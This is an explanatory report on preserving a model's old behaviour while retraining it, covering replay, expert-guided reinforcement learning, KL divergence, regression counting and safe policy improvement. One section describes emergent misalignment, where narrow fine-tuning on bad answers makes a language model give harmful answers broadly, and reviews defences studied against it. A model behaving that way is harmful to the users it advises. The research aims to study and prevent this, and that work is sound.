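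Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate an expert by raising the probability of each token in the expert's answer. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and receives a reward for each, often 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. The reinforcement-learning methods below compare several answers to the same question instead of training a value network, so they avoid the bootstrapping errors that can ruin a robot's policy.

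Mixing in old data is an established way to limit the loss of a model's other language skills during retraining. In 2022, OpenAI did this by adding pretraining text to the reinforcement learning of InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model.

### Replaying text that the model writes itself

The original pretraining text is often secret or too large to pass on. A language model can write a substitute, however, because it learned to produce text like the text it trained on. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, tested whether such self-generated text can replace the real thing. They minimised

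L = loss on new text + λ × loss on replayed text

One of the main experiments uses λ = 10, which gives the new text a weight of 1 in 11. This corresponds to a new-data share of about 9%.

In a small test, a model with two million weights learned four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding modulo 1,000. With ordinary training, its accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed as it learned each new one. In a second version, the researchers froze a copy of the model before each new task and also trained the model on problems and answers that the copy wrote. This eliminated the forgetting without any stored examples.

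The researchers also trained a larger model, with 205 million weights, first on 30 billion tokens of general web text and then on 10 million tokens of mathematical text. Replaying text the model had generated itself protected its general ability as well as replaying real pretraining text did. The researchers then tried LoRA, a common method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. With LoRA, the model learned less mathematics and forgot more than with ordinary fine-tuning, which is further evidence that freezing weights does not by itself preserve behaviour.

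The replay loss can be a next-token loss, which trains the new model to imitate each replayed text, or a retention loss, which trains it to match all the old model's probabilities for the next token. Suppose the old model continues "a cup of" with "tea" 60% of the time and "coffee" 40% of the time. A single replayed text contains only one of these words, while the retention loss uses both probabilities. On text generated by the old model, the two losses push the weights in the same direction on average, but the next-token loss is noisier.

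The difference between the two losses was much larger when the replayed text didn't come from the model's own pretraining data. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Llama's pretraining text is not public, so they replayed text collected for a different model, OLMo 3. With the next-token loss, this replay made Llama forget more than fine-tuning without replay, probably because the substitute text was itself new data that Llama had to learn. With the retention loss, the same text almost eliminated forgetting, because Llama was trained only to preserve its existing outputs on that text.

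Self-generated text worked equally well with the retention loss. The researchers gave Llama only the marker that opens a document, and it generated research abstracts, retellings of fairy tales and computer programs, much like the text it was presumably pretrained on.

Random samples may still miss rare abilities. If an ability appears in one of every 10,000 texts the model writes, a set of 1,000 texts has about a 10% chance of including it. Marek and colleagues measured forgetting in Llama by average accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge, a measure that would not reveal the loss of a rare ability. A developer who cares about a particular rare ability should add prompts that require it.

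Replay also cannot add capacity to a network that has none to spare. Marek and colleagues trained a model with six million weights on 100 billion tokens, about 17,000 tokens per weight, and then fine-tuned it on Spanish. It could improve its Spanish only by losing English, and the strength of the retention loss only changed the balance between the two. A model of the same size trained on 20 tokens per weight improved its Spanish without losing English. This matters for small released models, because developers train some of them on as many as 60,000 tokens per weight.

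A lower learning rate also reduced forgetting, but the model needed more updates to learn the same amount. Below a certain point, lowering the rate further did not reduce forgetting, much as smaller steps did not change the path of the weights in the two-weight example. Replay kept forgetting low even at a high learning rate, so the model reached its target sooner.

### When old data improve the new skill

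Mixing old data into training can improve performance on the new task. Kotha and Liang (2026) found this effect, called replay, in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, which measured performance only on the new task. They trained models with 150 million weights on general web text and then on 4 million tokens of mathematics, computer code or instructions. With the right amount of old data, the models did as well as models without it would have done with up to 1.87 times as much new text. For code, the figure was only 1.09. Kotha and Liang had tuned the learning rate and the number of repetitions for the models without old data, so poor settings for those models are unlikely to explain the gain.

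Replay may help because fine-tuning damages general skills that the new task also needs. This explanation would fit the finding that replay helped most when pretraining had included little of the new kind of text. When three quarters of the new code was already in the pretraining text, replay no longer improved performance on code.

Kotha and Liang also tried a schedule resembling a two-step ramp, with a little of the new text appearing during pretraining and the rest at the end. The table shows how many times as much new text a model would need to match each result if it were trained on all the new text at the end, without replay.

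| New text | Replay at the end | Replay, with some new text moved earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| Mathematics | 1.85 | 2.49 |
| Instructions | 2.06 | 4.80 |

Introducing new text early helped on two of the three subjects, but a developer repairing a released model cannot do this because its pretraining is already over.

Replay is still possible during fine-tuning. Kotha and Liang fine-tuned Llama models with eight billion weights and found that replay raised accuracy by up to 4.5% on navigating websites and by 2% on questions in Basque. They had no access to Llama's original data, so they replayed similar public text. Replay makes training longer. If new data makes up a share *a* of the mix, seeing all the new text takes 1/*a* times as many updates, so training takes twice as long when the share is one half.

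### How much old data is enough

A small amount of replay can protect a skill from an earlier round of fine-tuning. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, Sheikh (2026) trained a model with nine billion weights on its own correct solutions to mathematics problems. One version was trained on 579 solutions about eight times each, and another on 4,480 solutions once each. Both then solved about 95% of the test problems.

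Sheikh next trained both versions on everyday instructions unrelated to mathematics. After 60 updates, the version that had seen repeated solutions had lost 13.1 percentage points more accuracy than the other. In a further run, two of the 32 examples in every batch were solutions from the first round, so about 94% of the data was new and the 60 updates used only 120 old examples. The extra loss shrank to 1.1 points, within the margin of error.

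The same amount of replay was less effective in two harsher tests, which used 20 updates at three times the learning rate. The table shows the accuracy of the version with repeated solutions after each test.

| Later training | Without replay | With replay |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday instructions | 59.3% | 91.5% |
| Puzzles with answers but no reasoning | 22.5% | 55.8% |

Replay prevented 89% of the extra loss in the first test but only 46% in the second, where the new examples rewarded the opposite of the old skill, so no single share of old data is safe in every case. A repair that contradicts some of the old behaviour probably needs more old data than one for an unrelated situation.

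The losses were mostly temporary. After the test with everyday instructions, five training updates on mathematical reasoning closed 98% of the gap between the two versions, so the later training had suppressed the skill without erasing it. The size of the loss varied almost fivefold between runs, so the exact benefit of replay is uncertain.

Sheikh traced the weakness to repetition of the same texts. A third version was trained on the 579 problems just as often, but with a different correct solution each time, and it lost almost nothing even without replay. A skill repaired by reusing a few hundred demonstrations hundreds of times may therefore pass every test and then disappear in the next round of training. Several different demonstrations of each correction might prevent this, though nobody has yet tested this in the robot repairs described earlier.

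Drayson (2026), in *Jupiter-N Technical Report*, gives a practical recipe. The aim was to improve Nemotron 3 Super, an open model with 120 billion weights, at operating a computer terminal, writing Welsh, and following British customs. Drayson combined nine datasets and trained on the shuffled mixture once, using LoRA. Three of the datasets replayed old behaviour:

- 8,200 new answers by the original model to general prompts
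- 2,060 examples of the original model's longer reasoning
- 15,000 examples from the original model's own instruction training

Together they made up 22% of the roughly 116,000 examples, and new data made up the other 78%. New data accounted for about 90% of the tokens because the terminal sessions were so long. Drayson first tested the proportions on a model with four billion weights. The mixture stayed constant throughout training.

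| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal tasks | 43.6% | 52.7% |
| Easy science questions in Welsh | 54.0% | 72.0% |
| General knowledge in Welsh | 56.0% | 61.3% |
| Following simple written constraints | 79.9% | 81.0% |
| School mathematics | 93.6% | 94.0% |
| Harmful tasks completed (lower is better) | 78.6% | 73.4% |

In this table, the model improved on its new skills and got no worse on the old ones. But few of the tests cover abilities that the new data did not target, so they are weak evidence about old skills. The large model was also never trained without replay, so the gentle learning rate or LoRA may partly explain why it kept its old skills.

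### Expert solutions among the model's own attempts

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the model already does. If the model never solves a problem, all its attempts get zero reward and it learns nothing from them. An expert's solution, often written by a stronger model, gives it a successful example, but the expert may write very differently from the model being trained.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, group one expert solution with seven of the model's own attempts at each problem. Their method, LUFFY, calculates each solution's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from that solution's reward. Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

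If all seven attempts fail, the average is 1/8 and the expert's advantage is 1 − 0.125 = 0.875. If three succeed, the expert's advantage is 0.5, and if all seven succeed it is zero. The expert share stays at one eighth, but the expert's influence on each problem fades as the model learns to solve it, without anyone having to set a schedule.

LUFFY also changes how much each expert token counts. A plain version would weight each one by its current probability *p*, so training would mostly reinforce tokens that were already likely. LUFFY replaces *p* with p / (p + 0.1). This raises the weight in the gradient of a token with a 1% probability from 0.01 to 0.083 and lowers that of a token with a 90% probability from 0.9 to 0.09. Without this change, performance rose quickly at first but ended level with ordinary reinforcement learning.

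LUFFY averaged 50.1 across six mathematics tests, compared with 45.5 for reinforcement learning alone. Adding a plain imitation loss to reinforcement learning lowered the average to 40.1, so expert data hurt performance when the model copied it indiscriminately. On three tests outside mathematics, LUFFY scored 57.8, compared with 44.8 for imitation followed by reinforcement learning. LUFFY's training reward still dipped at the beginning, while the model was mainly copying the expert.

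Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, studied models that already follow instructions, which makes their work more relevant to repair. When they trained one such model on expert solutions alone, its accuracy fell at first, recovered to above its starting level, and finally declined slightly as the model memorised the examples. Their method, CHORD, combines both kinds of learning in one loss:

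L = (1 − μ) × reinforcement-learning loss + μ × imitation loss

They lowered the expert weight μ from 0.9 to 0.05 over the first 200 updates and compared this with fixed weights of 0.02, 0.1 and 0.5. The falling weight led to a higher reward than any of the fixed weights. Reinforcement learning alone could do better than the larger fixed weights, and a fixed weight of 0.02 did not clearly improve on it.

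The timing of the expert's influence seems to have mattered, as well as the amount. If the weight falls in a straight line and training lasts 1,500 updates, the longest that Zhang and colleagues allowed, its average is (200 × 0.475 + 1,300 × 0.05) / 1,500, or about 0.11. The fixed weight of 0.1 was almost the same but did worse. However, this schedule starts with the expert and shifts to the model's own experience, which is the opposite of Tappler and colleagues' ramp, and the reward still dipped early on.

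A second version of CHORD keeps μ at 0.1 but multiplies the imitation loss on each token by p(1 − p), where p is the probability the model assigns to that token. This weight is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%, so the model learns most from the expert tokens it is uncertain about. The table compares both versions with other ways of training. The first three columns are mathematics competitions, and MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects.

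| Training | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MMLU-Pro | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8 | 11.7 | 6.7 | 24.7 | 46.2 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 52.1 | 13.2 | 8.5 | 45.8 | 77.1 |
| Best imitation, then reinforcement learning | 58.4 | 17.1 | 16.3 | 51.3 | 76.1 |
| CHORD, falling weight | 60.8 | 18.1 | 17.9 | 43.3 | 77.6 |
| CHORD, fixed weight with token weighting | 62.5 | 18.2 | 17.2 | 56.2 | 78.5 |

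The falling weight did well in mathematics but relatively poorly on MMLU-Pro, and the model copied the expert's long-winded style. The fixed weight with token weighting matched or beat the falling weight almost everywhere, so choosing which parts of a solution to copy can evidently make a schedule unnecessary.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a gradual start, raising μ from 0 to 0.3 and then lowering it, with token weighting throughout. This was the closest test of a rising expert share in this group of experiments. Rewards were slightly higher during training, but the final results hardly differed. Patil and colleagues saw a similar pattern in image classifiers.

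Another variant set μ to a threshold minus the average reward, or to zero once the average reward exceeded the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the tool-use score was 78.1, slightly better than with the preset schedule. With a threshold of 0.7, it fell to 75.6, lower than with reinforcement learning alone. Adjusting μ based on performance can therefore work, but the threshold needs tuning, as the preset schedule does.

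LUFFY gives unlikely tokens more weight, while CHORD almost ignores them. The difference may be due to the models each started from. Yan and colleagues mainly trained LUFFY on models without instruction training, which had less established behavior to lose. When Zhang and colleagues gave unlikely tokens more weight in the models they used for CHORD, performance collapsed. But repairing a policy requires making at least some unlikely actions more likely, so CHORD's weighting could fail to correct a mistake that the policy strongly favors.

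In *E³-TIR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026), the expert provides only the beginning of some solutions, as in Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning, and the model continues from points where it is uncertain what to do next. With 16 attempts per problem, results were best when about half started from an expert's work. The method discards these expert-guided attempts whenever the model's best independent attempt earns at least as much reward, so the share of expert-guided attempts falls to zero one problem at a time.

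On ten tests of mathematics and question answering, a model with three billion weights averaged 46.7 with this method, compared with 44.2 for imitation followed by reinforcement learning. Training on a plain weighted sum of the two losses made performance collapse. On HotpotQA, a test that requires searching for facts, the resulting model scored 22.4, compared with 51.4 for this method. The main component tests did not compare the discarding rule with a constant expert share, so they do not show how much the changing share contributed.

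### How far the model moves from its old behaviour

The divergence that distillation penalises in robot policies is called the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence. Suppose the old model answers a question with "yes" half the time and "no" half the time. If the new model says "yes" 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) = 0.51. At 99% it is 1.61, and it grows without limit as the probability of "no" approaches zero. The measure is not symmetrical. Swapping the old and new models in the formula gives 0.37 and 0.64, and the divergence here never exceeds 0.69. The first version is therefore much more sensitive when a model stops doing something it used to do.

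Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that the distance between the retrained model and the old one predicts forgetting. They measured this distance only on the new task, so a developer can use it without listing all the old abilities. They trained a language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. At the same performance on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved old abilities better than imitation did, even without a penalty for moving away from the old model.

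This happens because a task often has several correct answers. Suppose the old model gives a correct answer A 60% of the time, another correct answer B 20% of the time, and a wrong answer 20% of the time. Reinforcement learning removes the wrong answer and can keep the other two in proportion, at 75% and 25%. Training on an expert who always writes B teaches the model to abandon A, even though A is also correct. The divergence, measured from the new model to the old, is 0.22 with reinforcement learning and 1.61 with the expert's answers. Shenfeld and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards converges to the correct policy closest to the old one by this measure.

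The researchers tested the explanation on a small network trained to label handwritten digits as even or odd, where any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even picture. The network could also classify pictures of clothing, and they measured how much of that ability it lost. A curve based on the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%. In language models, the KL divergence explained 71%.

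Imitation did at least as well as reinforcement learning when the examples suited the network. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which correct labels would change the network least, and training on those caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In another test, the source of the examples mattered more than whether training included wrong answers. A model that imitated its own correct answers changed about as little as one trained with full reinforcement learning, while a method that also learned from wrong answers but took its examples from other models behaved like ordinary imitation.

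When two routes around an obstacle are equally short, the expert should therefore demonstrate the one the robot already prefers. Results from Zhang and colleagues support this rule. When they took expert solutions from a weaker model whose style was closer to their own model's, the tool-use score after imitation and reinforcement learning rose from 76.1 to 77.7. The rule is less useful beside the lava, where the robot almost always moves east and any successful repair has to change its behaviour a lot.

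Later evidence linking KL divergence to forgetting is weaker. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than imitation, but the correlation between divergence and forgetting was only 0.52. A linear fit would explain about 27% of the variation, and some models with larger divergences forgot less than others with smaller ones. The study estimated each divergence from 100 examples, so measurement noise may partly explain the weaker correlation.

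Sheikh's experiments also show that a developer should not use KL divergence alone to judge whether a repair will last. One model's outputs moved three quarters as far as those of the model trained on repeated solutions, yet it lost less than two points more than the once-trained model in the harsh tests. This does not contradict Shenfeld and colleagues, because Sheikh measured how well a recent skill survives later training, not how much old ability the first training destroys.

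Shenfeld and colleagues do not know why a larger shift on the new task disrupts old abilities. They also did not test learners that, like the Mario agents, reuse experience from a replay buffer. Divergence on repair examples is a useful warning sign, but it cannot show which old behaviour has changed, so the developer also needs examples of the old behaviour.

### When narrow training causes broad misbehaviour

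Besides erasing skills, fine-tuning can cause a worse problem called *emergent misalignment*, in which a small amount of training on bad behaviour in one subject makes a model behave harmfully in many others. For example, a model fine-tuned on misleading answers about car repairs might also give dangerous answers about personal relationships, which the training data never mentioned. These answers are regressions in the sense used throughout this report, but testing the model only on car repairs would not reveal them.

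Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested defences for companies that let customers fine-tune their models through an online service. The company controls the training process, so it can add its own examples or extra losses to whatever the customer supplies. They compared five approaches:

- penalising the KL divergence from a safe model
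- penalising changes in the network's internal features
- adding an internal signal for "evil" behaviour during training, so that the weights have less need to learn it
- mixing in examples from a general instruction dataset
- adding a prompt during training that asks for the bad behaviour, so that the model associates it with that request

A good defence had to prevent broad misbehaviour while letting the model learn the customer's narrow task, even when that task involved bad answers. It also had to keep harmless fine-tuning effective and the model's answers coherent. Mixing in general examples gave the best results overall when the researchers selected them by *perplexity gap*. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a model, and the gap is the difference in perplexity between a well-behaved model and a misaligned one.

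Selecting examples this way makes sense because many ordinary examples do little to preserve good behaviour. A well-behaved and a misaligned model may give the same recipe for soup but different advice about a lost wallet, so training on the wallet example does more to preserve good behaviour. Wołczyk and colleagues similarly found that the choice of old states determined which of a robot's skills survived. The method requires a misaligned model for comparison, and examples selected to guard against one kind of misbehaviour may not protect against another.

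Jupiter-N provides limited evidence about ordinary fine-tuning. The drop in harmful completions in the table comes from a test of 110 malicious tasks with step-by-step reasoning switched off. With reasoning on, the rate fell from 55.4% to 53.8%. The replayed examples may have helped prevent an increase, but Drayson did not report the same test on a large model trained without them. The new data also contained no deliberately harmful subject, so this was a much easier test than Kaczér and colleagues' test.

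## Testing whether the repaired policy kept its performance

Suppose a developer tests the robot on 1,000 cases. The original policy passes 950 of them and the repaired policy passes 970, so the success rate has risen from 95% to 97%. But a case-by-case comparison shows that the repaired policy fails some cases the original passed.

| | Repaired policy passes | Repaired policy fails |
|---|---|---|
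| Original policy passes | 920 | 30 |
| Original policy fails | 50 | 0 |

The repair fixed all 50 old failures but broke 30 cases that used to work. A different repair that fixed 20 of those failures and broke nothing would also score 97%. A developer would much rather release the second repair, but the average score doesn't show the difference between them.

### Counting regressions

Researchers who work on image classifiers call regressions *negative flips*. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) define the negative flip rate as the share of all test cases that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong. For the robot, this rate is 3%. The paper also compares two networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Both had an accuracy of 78.3%, but their results differed on 10.4% of the pictures. If half of those differences are negative flips,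 replacing one network with the other gives a negative flip rate of 5.2% with no change in accuracy.

A model that makes few errors cannot have many negative flips, so Yan and colleagues also use a relative rate:

relative rate = negative flip rate / (old accuracy × new error rate)

The denominator is the rate expected if the two models made errors independently. For the robot, the relative rate is 0.03 / (0.95 × 0.03) = 1.05. The repaired policy therefore fails slightly more often where the old one succeeded than an unrelated policy with the same error rate would. For two small networks trained separately on the same pictures, the relative rate was only 0.30.

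To reduce negative flips, Yan and colleagues add a retention loss that gives every picture a weight of α, plus a further β if the old model classified it correctly. The table shows results for a new network with the same design as the old one. The old network had an error rate of 30.2%.

| α | β | Negative flips | New error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6.4% | 30.3% |
| 0 | 1 | 5.3% | 31.5% |
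| 1 | 0 | 3.9% | 31.1% |
| 1 | 5 | 2.4% | 30.5% |
| 1 | 20 | 6.9% | 33.6% |

Training the new model to copy the old one only on examples the old one got right worked less well than copying it on every example. Yan and colleagues attribute this to the new network having to learn the old one's behaviour from all the examples. Learning that behaviour matters less in a repair, where the new policy starts as a copy of the old one, but starting from the old weights did not prevent negative flips in their experiments.

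*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) studies updates that add new classes. During training, the method gives the new classes a bonus that is later removed, which forces the network to separate the old classes more clearly. It also trains the network to match both the old model and a separately trained new one. On ImageNet, negative flips fell from 9.2% to 6.0%, compared with 7.6% for the better version of Yan and colleagues' method. A repaired policy usually gains no new actions, so it may benefit less from this method.

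A developer can also use regressions to decide whether to accept an update. In the robot's tests, 80 outcomes changed, 50 for the better and 30 for the worse. If fixes and regressions were equally likely, a split at least this favourable would occur less than 2% of the time, so the repair would pass an ordinary statistical test. If each regression counts twice, the score is 50 − 60 = −10, and the developer would reject the repair. *SAGE* (2026), which is for agents that improve by editing their own skills, compares results case by case, gives regressions more weight than fixes, and accepts an edit only when the evidence is strong. On one mathematics benchmark, the regression rate fell from 36.5% to 0%, and the final score rose from 34.2 to 48.8.

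Regression tests must describe correct behaviour, or they will block fixes to old mistakes. *Self-Regression-Test* (2026) reports an experiment with 60 agent skills whose faulty outputs had been recorded as verified. Tests based on those outputs blocked 31% of the correct fixes. Letting the system retire outdated tests reduced this to 8%, while the share of harmful edits it missed rose only from 11% to 12%.

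Chance can also produce apparent regressions, as in Wu and colleagues' drone tests. If the robot has a 5% chance of failing any crossing, about 48 in 1,000 cases (0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75%) will pass one round of tests and fail the next, even if the policy is unchanged. The 30 regressions in the table would then not be evidence of damage, so the developer has to repeat each case. If the original policy passes a case 20 times out of 20 and the repaired one passes it 10 times out of 20, the regression is almost certainly real.

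Repeating tests with small variations can also reveal a loss of robustness. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes updates that make a model less robust on cases the old one handled. For example, the robot might still pass when it starts from its usual cell but fail after one extra wheel slip.

### Where the tests come from

Tests beside the lava are necessary to confirm the repair, but they measure almost nothing about performance on the rest of the floor. A robot that had forgotten how to cross the middle could still pass them all, because none of them covers that area. With Kang and colleagues' walking robot, for example, the repair that looked best in a repeat of the original search also made the robot fall more often on random terrain.

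The developer needs a second set of tests drawn from ordinary operation, in which each situation appears as often as it does in real use. A third set can cover rare situations that the policy handled well before retraining, since a random sample would mostly miss them. None of these test cases should appear in the training data, because the policy could have memorised them.

*A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to search for a policy's failures by recombining past runs and using a learned model to predict which new ones will fail. On two simple control tasks, this found significantly more faults than the same number of random runs. The search looks for unsafe events instead of low rewards, because a car that ignores stop signs may arrive sooner and earn more reward. But because the search favors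 runs that are likely to fail, only the random tests can be used to estimate how often the policy fails in use.

### What a clean set of tests proves

If a policy fails with probability p, it passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

If a policy passes n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 5,000 clean tests, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.06%. At that rate, a fleet that makes 100,000 crossings a day would have 60 failures a day. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean tests, and a single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

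The bound applies to the average over all the situations in the tests, so it can be much weaker for any one situation. If one crossing in 100 passes through a certain doorway, 5,000 tests include only about 50 visits to it, and the bound for those visits is 3/50, or 6%. Repeating 50 fixed cases 100 times does not justify the bound for 5,000 tests either, because the repeats are not independent samples of what the robot will meet.

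Passing the tests is also weaker evidence when a developer tries many versions. A policy with a failure rate of 0.06% has a 5% chance of passing all 5,000 tests. If a developer trains 20 such policies and releases any that pass, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. The developer can avoid this by choosing a version before testing it on fresh cases.

### The worst drop during training

Tests of the final policy miss any temporary loss along the way. A simple measure of that loss is

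worst drop = min over n of J(policy n) − J(original policy)

where J is the average return or success rate and policy n is the policy after update n. For the robot whose success rate fell from 95% to 70% before it settled at 99%, the worst drop is −25 points. Li and colleagues' stability term is the same measure when the old policy is the baseline.

The minimum should cover every version the developer deploys. If the policy learns while deployed, that includes every version training produces. If the developer releases repairs in rounds, it includes one version per round. If the developer retrains a copy and tests it before release, it includes only the final version.

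Catching a short dip requires frequent tests, which is why the stability-gap experiments tested every few steps. But the lowest of many noisy measurements exaggerates the drop. Suppose a policy always has a true success rate of 95%, and the developer checks it 100 times with 100 crossings each. The lowest result will typically be about 89%, which looks like a drop of 6 points even though the policy hasn't changed. Testing the unchanged policy equally often shows how much of a measured drop is noise.

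An average score can hide a temporary loss as well as a permanent one. In *TAME*, Hamm and Zhang (2026) tested language-model systems that repeatedly rewrite their own prompts on six kinds of mathematical task. These systems do not retrain the model, but they use every new prompt they accept. When prompts were accepted on their average score alone, 13 of 30 runs at some point used a prompt that scored more than 20 points below the starting score on one kind of task, even though the average had risen each time. In one run, the average rose from 39% to 61% while the geometry score fell from 29% to 8%. All 30 runs had recovered from these losses by the end, so a final test would have missed them.

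The choice of reference version also matters because small losses can accumulate. If each version may score up to 5 points lower than the previous one, ten updates can lower the score by 50 points. In Hamm and Zhang's simulations of strongly conflicting tasks, 20% to 58% of runs lost more than 20 points when each version was compared with the previous one. Comparing with the original reduced this share to under 1%, but the average score improved by 13 to 20 points less than when the system accepted any gain. AeroRSI's retention targets also risk letting losses accumulate. A developer who repairs a policy in rounds can guard against this by keeping the original policy's test results as a permanent reference.

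### Accepting a policy only on recorded evidence

Every test so far requires running the new policy, which may be too dangerous without a good simulator. *Safe policy improvement* uses records of the old policy instead. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) gives the condition as

Pr(J_new ≥ J_old − ζ) > 1 − δ

where δ is the accepted risk of error and ζ the tolerated loss. As *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, a policy can meet this condition without being an improvement.

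Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, estimate the new policy's return by weighting each recorded run:

weight = product over all moves of new(a | s) / old(a | s)

Suppose the old policy moves south beside the lava 10% of the time and the new one does so 90% of the time. A recorded run with one such move gets a weight of 9, and a run with two gets 81. The average of the weighted returns is an estimate of how well the new policy would do.

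Thomas and colleagues use a fifth of the runs to choose a candidate and the rest for a single test. The method accepts the candidate if the lower confidence bound on its return is at least the old policy's estimated return. Otherwise, the method reports that it found no solution. The split matters because testing two candidates on the same runs can double the risk of error.

On Mountain Car, a standard control task, the strictest version of the test needed 900 recorded runs to produce an improvement, or 400 with a more careful choice of candidate policy. A version with simplifying assumptions, which are usually not quite true but allow tighter bounds, could work with as few as 50 runs. The rate of wrong acceptances stayed below 0.6%, under the permitted 5%.

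The risk adds up over repeated repairs. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* gave an upper bound of 2δ for any number of rounds, but *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this to kδ for k rounds. With δ = 5%, the bound after ten rounds is 50%. Keeping the total risk at 5% over ten rounds requires a δ of 0.5% in each round.

The method works poorly for some repairs. A robot that always takes the action with the highest estimate never moves south beside the lava, so its records contain no run with the corrected move. The estimate of the repaired policy's return is then too low, and the test tends to reject a good repair. Long runs are also a problem, because each run's weight is the product of one ratio per move. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, cite a result that the amount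 of data needed grows exponentially with the length of the run. The test also measures only average return, so with enough data it would accept the robot with 30 regressions.

Researchers still use this kind of test. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) adopts a new policy only if a test on held-out data certifies that it beats the old one, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies a similar test to unsafe answers from language models. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that such tests can only certify policies that are already safe. Its own method makes an unsafe policy fit for use by filtering the policy's actions.

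### Changing the policy only where data are plentiful

Laroche and colleagues' method, SPIBB, builds caution into training. It counts how often each action was taken in each state in the recorded data. Where the count is below a threshold N, the new policy copies the old policy's probability for that action. The new policy gives all the remaining probability to the best action among those recorded at least N times in that state.

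Suppose in one cell the old policy moves east 70% of the time, south 20%, north 6% and west 4%. If only east and south reach the threshold, the new policy keeps north at 6% and west at 4%. It gives the other 90% to whichever of east and south has the higher estimated value.

Laroche and colleagues tested this on a 25-cell grid with 100,000 randomly generated datasets. Ordinary training raised the average return but sometimes produced disastrous policies, even from large datasets, because it relied on actions that occurred only once or twice in the data. SPIBB's average return over the worst 1% of datasets stayed above the old policy's return, except when the threshold was low and the datasets were very small. A neural-network version, tested on a simulated helicopter task, replaced exact counts with a measure of how many similar states the data contained. With a threshold of at least 8, this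 version beat the old policy even in the worst 10% of runs, but it has no formal guarantee.

For the exact version, the new policy's return is, with probability 1 − δ, at most this far below the old one's:

ζ = [4V / (1 − γ)] × √[(2 / N) × log(2 × S × A × 2^S / δ)]

V is the largest possible size of the return, and S and A are the numbers of states and actions. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, applied the formula to a river-boat task with 25 states and five actions. The old policy's return was about 30 and the best possible was 43. They calculated that guaranteeing a loss of no more than 8 would require about 1.8 million records of an action in a state before the policy could change its use of that action there. That figure matches δ = 0.95; the intended δ = 0.05 gives about 2.1 million. In practice, a threshold of 7 records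 worked best.

Scholl and colleagues also proved that Soft-SPIBB, a popular variant that allows small changes everywhere, lacks the guarantee its inventors claimed. *More for Less* (2023) derives tighter bounds, which let SPIBB start improving on the old policy with about half as much data in the grid task. This reduction is useful but far too small to close a gap between 7 records and 2 million.

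SPIBB preserves old behaviour where records are scarce, whereas a retention loss preserves it where the developer has judged it sound. The old behaviour beside the lava is wrong, but the records contain few moves south, so SPIBB would preserve the mistake. Expert demonstrations could supply the missing records, but SPIBB's guarantee assumes that the old policy collected the data. When Laroche and colleagues used data from random moves instead, SPIBB still did better than the methods they compared it with, but it was not always safe with 20 or fewer recorded runs and a threshold of 10 or less.
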